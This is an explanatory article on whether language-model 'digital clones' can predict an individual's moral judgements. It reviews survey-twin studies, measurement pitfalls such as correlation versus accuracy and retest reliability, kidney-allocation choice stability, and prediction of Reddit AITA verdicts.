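# Can a digital clone predict a person's moral judgements?

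## What it takes to predict one person's moral judgement

A digital clone is a large language model that a developer has fitted to one real person, so that it answers questions as that person would. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Unless it is fitted to someone, it gives general-purpose answers that don't represent any particular person. Developers fit it by supplying material from the person, such as essays, letters, an interview, a long survey or a record of past choices. Researchers also call clones digital twins, simulations or agents. Social scientists would like to use them as cheap substitutes for survey respondents, and some developers imagine clones that negotiate, work or even date on their owners' behalf. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes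 these hopes and reports a large test of them, with disappointing results.

Predicting moral judgements is one narrow use of a digital clone. The clone has to predict what one person, with her own history and inconsistencies, will say about a question such as whether it is wrong to break a promise to a dying friend. People disagree about the answer, but the clone only has to match hers, whether or not it is wise.

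### Three ways to build a clone

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of texts or answers, which changes its weights (the internal numbers that determine its output). For example, a developer could fine-tune a model on the work of a newspaper columnist who has replied to readers' moral dilemmas for twenty years. The developer pairs each letter with the columnist's reply and trains the model until, given the letter, it assigns a high probability to the words the columnist wrote. The model then answers a new letter in the columnist's manner and, if the training has worked, gives the verdict the columnist would give.

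Not every fine-tuned model in this literature is a clone of that kind. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, fine-tuned a model on the interviews, surveys and answers of many participants and tested it on participants outside the training set. Such a model learns how people's accounts of themselves tend to relate to their answers. It still needs an individual's own data in its input to predict her answers.

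To prompt a model with personal data, the developer puts the person's interview, survey answers or past verdicts into its input, followed by the new question. The model's weights don't change. If the input records that a man thinks it is never justified to claim a benefit he is not entitled to, the model may predict that he also condemns dodging a train fare. Much of the recent work uses Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of survey answers from more than two thousand Americans. Peng and colleagues gave the model each person's answers to over 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. A summary a tenth as long worked nearly as well, so the amount of text seems to matter less than one might expect.

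For each new question, retrieval selects the most relevant statements from a large store of the person's past statements. If a woman's clone were asked whether a doctor may lie to spare a patient distress, the system would retrieve her earlier answers about honesty and about trust in hospitals, and leave out what she said about her holidays. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built such a system from a long-running Dutch household panel. Their program turns every past answer and every new question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then scores each past answer by its similarity to the current batch of questions, and adds the highest-scoring answers to the prompt alongside a written profile of the person.

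Personal information improved the predictions slightly. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, predictions exactly matched 47.8% of answers to the panel's recurring questionnaires when the model had no personal information. This rose to 50.7% with 34 background facts such as age and income, 52.1% with the written profile, and 53.1% when retrieved answers were added to the profile. The questions covered health, work, family, religion and politics, so these results are evidence about predicting survey answers in general and only partly about predicting moral judgements.

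### The group, the person and the act

Suppose a survey asks a thousand people whether it is wrong to keep a banknote found on a shop floor. A model can predict their average rating well but predict the answer of one respondent, Ana, badly. Even if it predicts her answer correctly, it can be wrong about what she did when she found a banknote and nobody was looking.

Early successes were in predicting average moral judgements. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared moral ratings from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, with average human ratings of 464 short scenarios, ranging from yelling at a server to pulling someone out of the path of a car. The correlation was 0.95. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line.) The researchers plausibly guessed that the match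 was close because moral ratings depend heavily on features that are plain in text, such as an intentional agent, some damage and a vulnerable victim. The model's ratings differed more from people's where intuitions compete. Unlike people, GPT-3.5 did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

In the part of that study's data that the researchers broke down by group, the correlation stayed above 0.93 across genders and age groups. A single set of predictions fitted all these groups well, but it can't show how one person's judgements differ from another's, which is what a clone is meant to predict. Dillion and colleagues warned that language models approximate average judgements better than they capture variation.

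A later paper, *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026), allows a rough comparison between predicting national averages and predicting individuals. It used 36 questions on family and gender roles from an international survey covering 32 countries. Estimates of national average answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, had a correlation of 0.50 with the real averages. The researchers then gave the same model the sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and place of residence of 16,000 individual respondents and asked it to answer as each of them. Across about 547,000 answers, the correlation with the respondents' real answers was 0.28. This probably slightly overstates how well the model predicts individuals, because the figure pools all the questions, and some of the correlation comes from predicting which questions draw high answers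 from nearly everyone.

Personal data can also improve predictions about a group more than predictions about each person in it. In the Dutch study, the added data raised exact matches from 47.8% to 53.1%, while cutting the gap between the distribution of the clones' answers and that of the real answers by about 42%. If one clone wrongly answers yes and another wrongly answers no, the errors cancel out in the totals, so the clones can be accurate enough for a poll and still be wrong about Ana.

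Park and colleagues found that interviews and surveys improved predictions of people's survey answers but not of their choices in games played for real money, so success at predicting what people say does not necessarily extend to what they do.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

Even for group averages, a correlation of 0.95 can hide differences between predicted and human ratings. In a study published in *Scientific Reports*, Matthew Grizzard of Ohio State University and his colleagues collected ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations from 940 people. They compared the average ratings with predictions from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o. The predictions correlated highly with the human averages, but ChatGPT's ratings clearly differed from the human ones in 52 of the 60 situations, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably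 Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The models rated good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

Both findings can be true because correlation depends on the order and relative spacing of a model's ratings, while accuracy, in its various forms, measures whether they match or come close to the actual answers. Stretching or shifting all the model's ratings doesn't change the correlation. Say people rate four actions at −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a model rates them −4, −2, 2 and 4. The correlation is a perfect 1, but every rating is off by one or two points.

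Grizzard's team also found that one model used nine different scores across all 60 situations and the other used sixteen, while the human averages took 57 distinct values. So the models gave identical ratings to situations that people rated differently, which the high correlation also hid.

Some of the 52 gaps out of 60 may be too small to matter, because with enough raters even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. When Dillion and colleagues (2026) randomly split their human raters into two halves, the halves' average ratings differed by 0.23 points on a scale from −4 to 4. The size of a gap therefore matters as well as its existence. Which model predicts best also depends on the measure used. On the same 144 scenarios, GPT-5 had the highest correlation with human averages, 0.97, but its mean squared error was 1.00, which corresponds to a typical miss of about one point.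 Qwen-3-32B, a smaller open model from Alibaba, had the lowest mean squared error, 0.57, or a typical miss of about three quarters of a point.

The same split between accuracy and correlation appears when the target is an individual. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people of similar background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that has only their background might answer 3 for both, while a model with their full data might answer 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point each time, so they are equally accurate, but only the second model's answers show which person feels less in control. For one real question in their study, using the full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

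The correlation between people's answers and their clones' answers can be computed across many questions for one person (per-person) or across many people for one question (per-question). A model that gives everybody the average answer can do very well on the per-person correlation, since most people rate murder worse than queue-jumping. But it can't predict how people differ on any one question, so the per-question correlation is the one to use when judging whether a clone has captured what distinguishes one person from others. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, computed both for several models on Twin-2K-500. The per-person correlations were medium to large. The per-question correlations mostly fell below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

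### Scoring a clone against its person

Any test needs held-out questions, which the person has answered but whose answers the developer keeps from the model and uses only for scoring. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), the prompt contains the person's data, followed by a block of new questions with the word "Masked" in place of each answer. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes the split built into Twin-2K-500, with 500 questions used to create the clone and 88 used to test it.

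Even when the answer is masked, the rest of the interview may give it away. If a man says in his interview that he would never report his brother to the police, a test question about reporting a sibling measures the clone's reading more than its ability to predict. Peng and colleagues argue that we can't fully judge the scores from earlier interview-based studies without knowing how much the transcripts overlap with the test questions. Jia's team also separated the data by time, building each clone from answers given before 2023 and testing it on later ones.

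A score then needs something to stand against. The majority baseline is the score obtained by giving everyone the most common answer to each question. A demographic clone is a model that knows only facts such as a person's age, sex, education and party. Retest agreement is the share of questions that a person answers the same way when someone asks her again later, often after two weeks. Two ratios combine these:

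normalised accuracy = accuracy ÷ retest agreement

share of the gap closed = (accuracy − baseline) ÷ (retest agreement − baseline)

Suppose two hundred people answer fifty yes/no moral questions, then answer them again two weeks later. They give the same answer both times in 80% of cases. Predicting that everyone will give the most common answer to each question is right 60% of the time.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
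|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 60% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Demographic clone | 62% | 0.775 | 0.10 |
| Clone with each person's interview | 70% | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| The person, two weeks later | 80% | 1 | 1 |

The interview clone has a normalised accuracy of 0.875, but the majority baseline, which uses no information about the individual, already scores 0.75. The share of the gap closed is more modest, since the interview clone gets half of the way from a generic guess to the person's own consistency. This share can still look large when the gap is small. If the baseline were 78% and retest agreement 80%, a clone at 79% would also close half the gap, despite beating the baseline by only one percentage point. The share also depends on the baseline. Measured from the demographic clone in the table, the interview clone closes 8 points out of 18, or 44%.

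The first published test of Twin-2K-500 shows why every report should include the baseline. Peng and colleagues report that it found an average accuracy of 72%, or 88% of retest accuracy, but included no demographic clone for comparison. They then invited the same participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and ran the missing comparisons. Clones with full personal data reached an accuracy of 0.748 and clones with 14 demographic facts reached 0.746, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

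That last number looks too high for random answers because of how Peng and colleagues define accuracy. They divide the average distance between the person's answers and the clone's by the length of the scale, then subtract the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the clone answers 6, the clone scores 0.833, whereas an exact-match rule would give it zero. When people's answers spread evenly over that scale, a program that always answers 4 scores about 0.71 on the distance measure and about 0.14 on exact matches. Percentages from different studies therefore can't be compared without first checking how each study calculated them.

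The same clones look somewhat better when measured by correlation. The average correlation across people, calculated separately for each question, was 0.197 with full data and 0.145 with demographics only. The 500 answers therefore helped the model rank people, but hardly brought its predictions closer to individuals' actual answers. Correlations were lower on questions where one answer looks more respectable than the other, which is a bad sign for moral questions because many of them are like this.

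### When a model beats the person's own repeat answer

A model can agree with a person more often than she agrees with herself on a retest, so retest agreement is not a ceiling on the model's accuracy. A small calculation shows how this can happen for a woman who agrees with herself only 80% of the time.

Suppose she has a settled leaning on whether it is wrong for parents to read a teenager's messages. Each time someone asks, she gives her usual answer with probability 0.85 and the other answer with probability 0.15, independently of what she said before. Her two answers agree if both are the usual one or both are the unusual one:

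0.85² + 0.15² = 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745

A model that always gives her usual answer matches her on any one occasion with probability 0.85, so its normalised accuracy is 0.85 ÷ 0.745, or about 1.14. The score exceeds 1 because her answer can vary on both occasions when she is compared with herself, but only on one when she is compared with the model. If she gives her usual answer with probability p, the model's agreement with her exceeds her agreement with herself by (1 − p)(2p − 1). This gap is zero if she never wavers (p = 1) or is equally likely to give either answer (p = 0.5). It is largest at p = 0.75, where she agrees with herself 62.5% of the time and the model agrees with her 75% of the time.

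A similar rule applies to correlations. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on measurement in psychology, gives the standard rule that a measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. Reliability can be measured here as the correlation between people's first and second answers. If that is 0.81, a noise-free predictor's correlation with people's answers can be as high as 0.90, which is above the retest correlation.

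A person's retest agreement only narrows the true ceiling on a model's accuracy to a range. An agreement of 0.745 could come from a person who wavers a little on every question, as in the example, and then the best possible model is right 85% of the time. It could also come from a person who is completely firm on 49% of the questions and answers the other 51% at random. Her agreement with herself is again 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.745, but no model can do better than 74.5% on average, because it will get only half of the random answers right. The ceiling could also be anywhere between 74.5% and 85%.

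The assumption of independence can fail too. A person may remember her first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which raises agreement. She may also change her mind between the two tests, which lowers agreement even though neither answer was careless. Retest agreement is therefore a good benchmark, as Park and colleagues call it, but not a strict limit, and a normalised accuracy slightly above 1 does not prove that a model can predict someone's judgements better than she can herself. Researchers have to measure how much people waver on moral questions in particular, as they have done for choices about who should receive a kidney.

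### What "reliably" could mean

In the weakest sense, a clone predicts a person's moral judgements if it beats a generic guess. A clone that fails this test has learned nothing useful about the individual, however fluent its answers. The clones in Peng's study were only 1.4 points more accurate than a model with no personal data, and not clearly more accurate than one given 14 demographic facts about the person.

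In a stronger sense, a clone predicts a person's judgements if it matches their answers as often as their own repeat answers do. This standard is demanding for someone with firm views but easy to meet for someone without them. If a man gives his usual answer only 60% of the time, he agrees with himself 52% of the time, and a coin flip agrees with him 50% of the time. The coin's normalised accuracy, which is its agreement with him divided by his agreement with himself, is therefore 0.96. A reader who sees a figure like that should check the retest agreement to see whether there was a stable judgement to predict.

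"Reliably" could also mean accurately enough to act on, in which case the accuracy required depends on how the prediction will be used. A researcher looking for confusing survey questions can tolerate many more wrong answers about individuals than a family consulting a clone about an unconscious patient's wishes. Overall accuracy may also hide the errors that matter most to the family. If 90 people in 100 say yes to a question, a clone that always says yes is right 90% of the time but wrong about every dissenter. Real clones tend to err in this direction. In Peng's study, their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of 164 outcomes, and Jia and colleagues found their clones least accurate for respondents with rare patterns of answers. Zhang and Ma conclude that clones are useful where they have been checked against human data for the same kind of task and the same level of inference.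 A good score on the average patient would therefore not validate a clone meant to speak for one patient.

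## Kidney allocation: predicting choices that people do not always repeat

Far more people need a kidney transplant than there are kidneys available, so someone has to decide who comes first. Researchers have turned this decision into a survey task in which each question describes two patients and one kidney, and the respondent picks the patient who should get it. The task suits a test of digital clones because one person can answer dozens of questions in a sitting, and researchers can repeat a question later to see whether she gives the same answer.

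Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, put this pair to several language models:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32 | 18 |
| Child dependents | 2 | 0 |
| Alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis | 0 | 0 |

Someone who thinks mainly about the years of life ahead will probably choose the 18-year-old, and someone who thinks about the two children will probably choose their parent. The models, which had no information about any respondent, tended to repeat one answer. In repeated runs, GPT-4o chose the 18-year-old every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the parent 97% of the time. Across 14 such pairs, about 17% of human answers went against the majority, but each model departed from its most common choice in only 0.2% to 6.2% of its answers. Running one model many times therefore doesn't reproduce the variety in people's answers.

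### Twenty choices shown, twenty predicted

Dickerson and colleagues tested whether a model could adapt to an individual, using choices that Duncan McElfresh and his colleagues had collected for *Indecision Modeling* (2020). Each of 132 people had made 40 choices between randomly generated patients, who differed in age, drinking and number of young dependents. The researchers put 20 of a person's choices into the model's prompt and asked it to make the other 20 as if it were that person. They also ran the test without the examples. This should be an easy test for a clone, because the examples and the test questions are the same kind and the patients differ in only three ways.

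For comparison, the researchers fitted two much simpler programs to the same 20 choices, separately for each person. One was a decision tree, which sorts pairs of patients by a short series of yes/no questions about their features. The other was a small neural network, which learns numerical weights linking the features to the choice. The percentages below are the share of held-out choices that each predictor got right when people had to choose one of the two patients.

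| Predictor | Without the person's choices | With 20 of the person's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5% | 51.0% |
| Decision tree | n/a | 76.6% |
| Small neural network | n/a | 82.4% |

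Four of the language models predicted more accurately when given examples of the person's choices, and four predicted less accurately. Their average accuracy was 58.6% without the examples and 58.4% with them, compared with 50% for random guessing.

All eight models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so models available in October 2026 may do better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most recent of the eight, improved the most with the examples, but it only matched the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemma 3, released at about the same time as Gemini 2.5 Pro, got slightly worse with them.

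The small neural network's results show that 20 choices contain enough information to predict the rest fairly well. But a separate experiment in the same work, which did not test clones, suggests that part of the gap of roughly 24 points comes from not knowing how these people choose in general, rather than from failing to understand individuals. Dickerson and colleagues pooled the first 30 choices of all 132 people, fine-tuned four open models on the pool, and tested them on everybody's last ten choices. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, went from 58.0% to 76.7%. Its input described the two patients but not the person choosing, so it could not tell respondents apart. It learned how these people choose in general, for example that they favour lighter drinkers more strongly than the original model did.

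A decision tree and a neural network trained on the same pooled choices scored 77.6% and 76.6%, so a model that learns only how people choose in general scores about 77%. The neural network fitted to each person scored about six points higher, but the decision tree fitted to each person did no better. This comparison is rough because the two experiments held out different choices, but the prompted models seem to have fallen short mostly because they did not capture how people in general trade off age, drinking and dependents.

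Personal data mattered more when people could also choose to flip a coin. In this version, the neural network fitted to each person scored 76.1%, against 66.6% for the one trained on pooled data. A likely reason is that some people choose the coin much more often than others, and 20 choices are enough to show this. The examples again helped the language models little, raising their average accuracy only from 46.5% to 47.8%.

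### How often people depart from their usual answer

Dickerson and colleagues report no retest of the 132 respondents, so the respondents' consistency is unknown. But the neural network, a simple program, predicted 82% of the choices. The choices are therefore at least that predictable, and inconsistency can't explain an accuracy of 58%.

To find the ceiling on prediction accuracy, researchers have to ask people the same questions more than once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited people online for ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which patient should receive a kidney. Six cases appeared in every session. The researchers expected nearly everyone to agree about three of them and to disagree about the other three. To make the repeated cases harder to recognise, they swapped the patients'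 positions on the screen and shuffled the order of the features. The first study described patients by four features, and its analysis covered 19 people. The second used five features and showed each repeated case twice per session, and its analysis covered 52 people.

Boerstler and colleagues report in their abstract that participants changed their responses to controversial cases about 10 to 18% of the time. For each person and each case, the researchers identified the patient the person chose more often and counted how many of their answers went to that patient. Someone who chooses Patient A in eight showings out of ten is 80% stable and has changed their response 20% of the time. The figure is not the share of people who changed their minds or the share of answers that differed from one session to the next. The results for individual controversial cases range from 10.3% to 14.2%, a narrower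 range than the abstract gives.

This definition gives the ceiling on accuracy, because a model that always predicts a person's usual answer will be right exactly as often as she gives that answer. The table compares that ceiling with the majority baseline.

| Repeated case | Most common answer for everyone | Each person's usual answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five features, controversial case 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 22.6 points |
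| Five features, controversial case 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 33.5 points |
| Five features, controversial case 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 16.0 points |
| Four features, most divisive case | 59.0% | 89.7% | 30.7 points |
| Four features, less divisive case | 92.0% | 95.3% | 3.3 points |

In controversial case 2, one patient would gain 10 years of life, supports an elderly dependent, has waited five years, could work 20 hours a week and is underweight. The other would gain 20 years, has no dependents, has waited three years, could work 40 hours a week and is obese. The participants split almost evenly, but each usually gave the same answer every time they saw the case. A clone could be most useful on questions like this, because the majority answer predicts a person's choice little better than chance, while the person is fairly predictable. On the cases that the researchers had meant to be easy, the majority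 answer and the person's own usual answer each matched the person's choice about 99% of the time, so a clone could not improve on the majority answer.

Retest agreement, as explained earlier, is lower than these ceilings. It is roughly 80 to 83% for the three controversial cases with five features, after allowing for the differences in stability between participants that Boerstler and colleagues report. A clone that always gave each participant's usual answer would therefore have a normalised accuracy above 1 on all three.

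The ceilings are somewhat inflated because the researchers identified each person's usual answer after seeing all the answers. Somebody who decided by coin flip in 20 showings would, on average, come out as 59% stable, although no model could predict her choices more than half the time. The ceilings are also averages that hide large differences between people, so even a very well-built clone can't be equally reliable for everyone. Twenty participants gave the same answer every time they saw controversial case 1, while nine were less than 70% stable. Only five of the 52 were perfectly stable across all six repeated cases.

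### Close calls

Boerstler and colleagues looked for the reason people changed their answers. Carelessness fits the data badly. In the three controversial cases with five features, people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1 in case 2. Leaving out quick answers didn't raise stability either. Accidental selections don't seem to explain much, because a window asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. The number of differences between the patients wasn't enough to cause the changes alone, since participants were 99% stable on one of the easy cases, where the patients also differed on all five features.

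Difficulty fits better. To measure it, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to infer from a series of choices how much weight a person gives to each feature. The model adds up the weighted features to give each patient a priority score, and the gap between the scores determines how likely the person is to choose one over the other:

ln(probability of choosing A ÷ probability of choosing B) = score of A − score of B

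Suppose a woman's weights are 0.2 for each year of life gained and 1.8 for each dependent. Patient A would gain ten more years than Patient B, but B has a dependent and A has none. The gap between their scores is 0.2 × 10 − 1.8 = 0.2, which gives her a 55% chance of choosing A. If B had no dependent, the gap would be 2 and the chance would be 88%. In the controversial cases, people's choices were more stable when their own weights put the two patients further apart. The correlation was 0.43, a clear link that still leaves most of the variation in stability unexplained.

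*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up by many of the same researchers, found similar results. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, with eight features per patient. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Their answers were less stable on cases that were harder according to the weights they themselves gave the features, and longer response times were again associated with lower stability.

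Boerstler and colleagues point out that answers to difficult cases are the most informative about how a person decides. This is a problem for anyone who wants to build a clone, because those are also the answers the person is least likely to repeat. If a man always gives the kidney to a patient who would gain 20 more years, we learn only that he cares about years of life. To learn how many years he would trade for one dependent, we have to ask about pairs he finds nearly equal.

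### Noise, indecision or a change of mind

Kidney choices are not unusually unstable. Boerstler and colleagues compare their study with an earlier one on sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the earlier study, 288 people, mostly British, rated six such actions on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", and rated them again about a week later. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, so by the square-root rule given earlier, a noise-free predictor could reach about 0.81. On average, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint between should and should not, with a range of 8 to 20% across the dilemmas. The retest agreement estimated above gives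 a comparable figure of 17 to 20% for the controversial kidney cases.

People might change their answers because they have thought again. The dilemma study tested this by bringing back 241 participants for a third round, on the reasoning that a considered change of mind should last. The changes mostly did not last, and the odds of a reversal between the second and third rounds were about five times higher for people who had already reversed on that dilemma between the first and second. Those who said that thinking or discussion had changed their mind accounted for only about 19% of the reversals. Scores on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking did not predict who would change, and tests of how much people like to reflect and how well they do it gave weak results in opposite directions. Growing confidence didn't explain the changes either, since people whose ratings stayed on the same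 side of the midpoint were no more likely to move towards the extremes than away from them.

Much of the instability therefore probably comes from people who lean only slightly one way and whose answers change with their mood, their tiredness or what they noticed first. If these changes are noise around a settled leaning, a clone should predict the leaning. Its developer would need to ask some questions more than once, because a single answer to a hard question may go against that leaning. A fair test would also compare the clone with the person's usual answer over several occasions. Otherwise even a perfect clone would lose 10 to 14 points on controversial cases.

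The same behaviour could also come from someone who doesn't favour either patient. A man who thinks that two patients have equally good claims may choose A on Monday and B on Thursday without having changed his view. Boerstler and colleagues note that such a person's way of deciding could still be stable. A clone that confidently names Patient A misrepresents him even on the days when he chooses A. It would be more accurate to say that he could choose either patient, but a test that counts only matching choices would not count that answer as correct.

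*Indecision Modeling* studied indecision, whereas earlier work had asked only which patient people preferred, so part of its data lets people flip a coin instead of choosing. Language models seldom took this option when Dickerson and colleagues offered it, even when it was reworded as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". After fine-tuning on the pooled choices, the models flipped coins fairly often, but usually not where people had. More than 60% of their coin flips fell on choices where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the people's own coin flips. A model can therefore get the overall rate of indecision about right and still mispredict most individual cases. Some of this error was unavoidable, since the fine-tuned models had no information about who was choosing.

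Some people do change how they decide, however. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session, and found that the models matched less closely the further apart the sessions were. Some participants seemed to take fewer features into account as they went on. Others varied from session to session, apparently at random. Models trained on the choices of the most unstable participants had error rates 5 to 16% higher than models of the stable ones, and for the unstable group the errors grew over time. If a person has changed how she decides, her old answers are out of date, and averaging them with the new ones would produce a clone that matches neither her old way of deciding nor her new one.

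Models fitted to small amounts of data differ from one another even when the person's choices follow the same rule, so this kind of change is easy to overestimate. Boerstler and colleagues checked for this with simulated participants who followed one fixed rule throughout. In the study with five features, models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on 88.6% of possible pairs. For real participants the figure was 79.6%, so only about nine of the 20 percentage points of disagreement come from the participants themselves. Models of different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs. Models of the same person from different sessions therefore agree only about six percentage points more than models of different people, which is a strong reason not to build a clone from a single session.

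### Reasons that a weighted sum leaves out

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every extra year or dependent counts the same as the one before. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation, but ten of them used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature unevenly. Some counted only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five to ten years, which the interviewer had told them was the average life expectancy on dialysis. Two would hold age against a patient only if he was much older than the other patient.

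Such a rule can mislead a fitted model. Suppose a man considers only whether a patient has any dependents. If most of his past choices involve patients with none or one, a weighted sum fitted to those choices will give each dependent a large weight. It will then predict that he strongly prefers a patient with three dependents to a patient with one, when he sees no difference between them. A decision tree or a neural network can fit a threshold, but only if the person's choices include pairs on either side of it.

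People also gave different reasons for using the same feature. Some interviewees counted heavy drinking against a patient because they expected him to take poor care of the new kidney, and others because they held him responsible for his illness. Both groups would choose the lighter drinker in an ordinary pair, so a model trained on those choices couldn't distinguish the two groups. But if the heavier drinker has been sober for three years, the people who worried about the new kidney may well change their choice, while those who blamed him for his past have less reason to. Interviewees also had different reasons for considering waiting time. Some took it as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of suffering, and some thought that whoever had waited longest should go first.

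Six of the 20 interviewees expressed uncertainty about their judgements, and some of them said that more information about the patients might change their decision. Four changed an opinion during the interview. The interviewers had chosen two of the three pairs from cases on which earlier participants had often changed their answers, so these counts probably overstate how much people waver on ordinary pairs.

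People don't always describe their reasoning accurately. An interviewee may explain an impulsive choice with a rule she didn't use, and 20 interviews can't show how often that happens. But explanations contain information that choices alone don't, and Dickerson and colleagues gave their models only the choices. Their test doesn't show whether a model would have predicted a person's choices better if it had also been given her explanations, for example that she ignores waiting time until it reaches five years.

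## Reddit verdicts: models trained on one person's past moral judgements

On r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum, someone describes a conflict, such as one over asking his girlfriend to stay out of the flat on poker night, and asks whether he was in the wrong. Other users reply with a verdict, for example NTA ("not the asshole") or YTA ("you're the asshole"), and usually explain it, which the kidney surveys did not ask participants to do. A frequent commenter can leave thousands of these verdicts.

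Lee and Goldwasser (2025), in *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs*, collected the forum's posts from November 2014 to June 2023 and picked the eight users who had commented most. Each had judged between 1,782 and 2,857 situations, for a total of 18,669 verdicts. The researchers sorted the verdicts into "acceptable", which included "no assholes here", and "unacceptable", which included "everyone sucks here". They dropped replies that only asked for more information. A model then had to predict, from the description of a situation, which verdict a particular user had given.

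### A score for lopsided verdicts

About 66% of the verdicts were "acceptable", so a program that always predicts "acceptable" would be right about 66% of the time without using any information about the person judging. Lee and Goldwasser therefore scored their models by macro F1, which gives the rarer verdict as much weight as the more common one. Each verdict has its own F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For "unacceptable", precision is the share of the model's "unacceptable" predictions that are right, and recall is the share of the person's "unacceptable" verdicts that the model correctly predicts.

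F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. A program that always answers "acceptable" has a precision of 0.658 and a recall of 1 on that verdict, so its F1 is 2 × 0.658 ÷ 1.658 = 0.79. It never answers "unacceptable", so its F1 on that verdict is 0 and its macro F1 is about 0.40. A program that guesses at random in the right proportions scores about 0.50. Lee and Goldwasser multiply their scores by 100, so these become 40 and 50.

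### Fine-tuning and SOLAR

The researchers first fine-tuned a separate model for each of the eight people on a random 60% of that person's verdicts, roughly 1,100 to 1,700 judgements. They used another 10% to adjust the training and kept 30% for the test. DeBERTa-v3, a small language model that classifies text, did best, scoring 70.9. BART (68.5) and FLAN-T5 (65.4), which were trained to write the person's comment along with the verdict, did worse. The researchers suggest that one person's history may be too little data for this larger task.

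Their own system, SOLAR, leaves the weights of the predicting model, GPT-4o, unchanged and retrieves parts of the person's history for each new question. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads each past situation and lists the values that conflict in it. It then reads the person's comment and records which value the person put first. In the poker-night case, the conflict might be between personal freedom and a partner's emotional needs.
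2. The first descriptions are often too specific to one story, so the system groups similar ones together. This produced 111 general values, such as "Boundary Awareness and Respect".
3. For a new situation, the system again identifies the values in conflict, and finds the five most relevant trade-offs in the person's past comments.
4. GPT-4o receives these five examples with the new situation and predicts "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

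Searching by values can find useful cases that a search by topic would miss. For a quarrel over who pays for a wedding, a topic search returns other wedding disputes, while a value search may return one about a loan between brothers.

### How much the person's own comments add

The table gives macro F1 for the main predictors. Two of the eight users rarely condemned anyone, so Lee and Goldwasser also reported those two users' scores separately. A situation counted as controversial if the most common verdict among Reddit users had less than 70% support.

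| Predictor | All eight people | Two lenient people | Controversial situations, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned on the person's verdicts | 70.9 | 59.3 | 56.3 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the person's verdicts | 70.5 | 53.9 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o with random comments by other people | 72.2 | 64.5 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o with the person's own random comments | 75.0 | 73.3 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4o with the person's verdicts on similar cases, without comments | 72.9 | 67.0 | 56.5 |
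| GPT-4o with the person's comments on similar cases | 76.8 | 72.9 | 55.7 |
| The same, with some opposite verdicts included | 77.4 | 74.4 | 57.5 |
| SOLAR | 78.1 | 73.1 | 60.6 |

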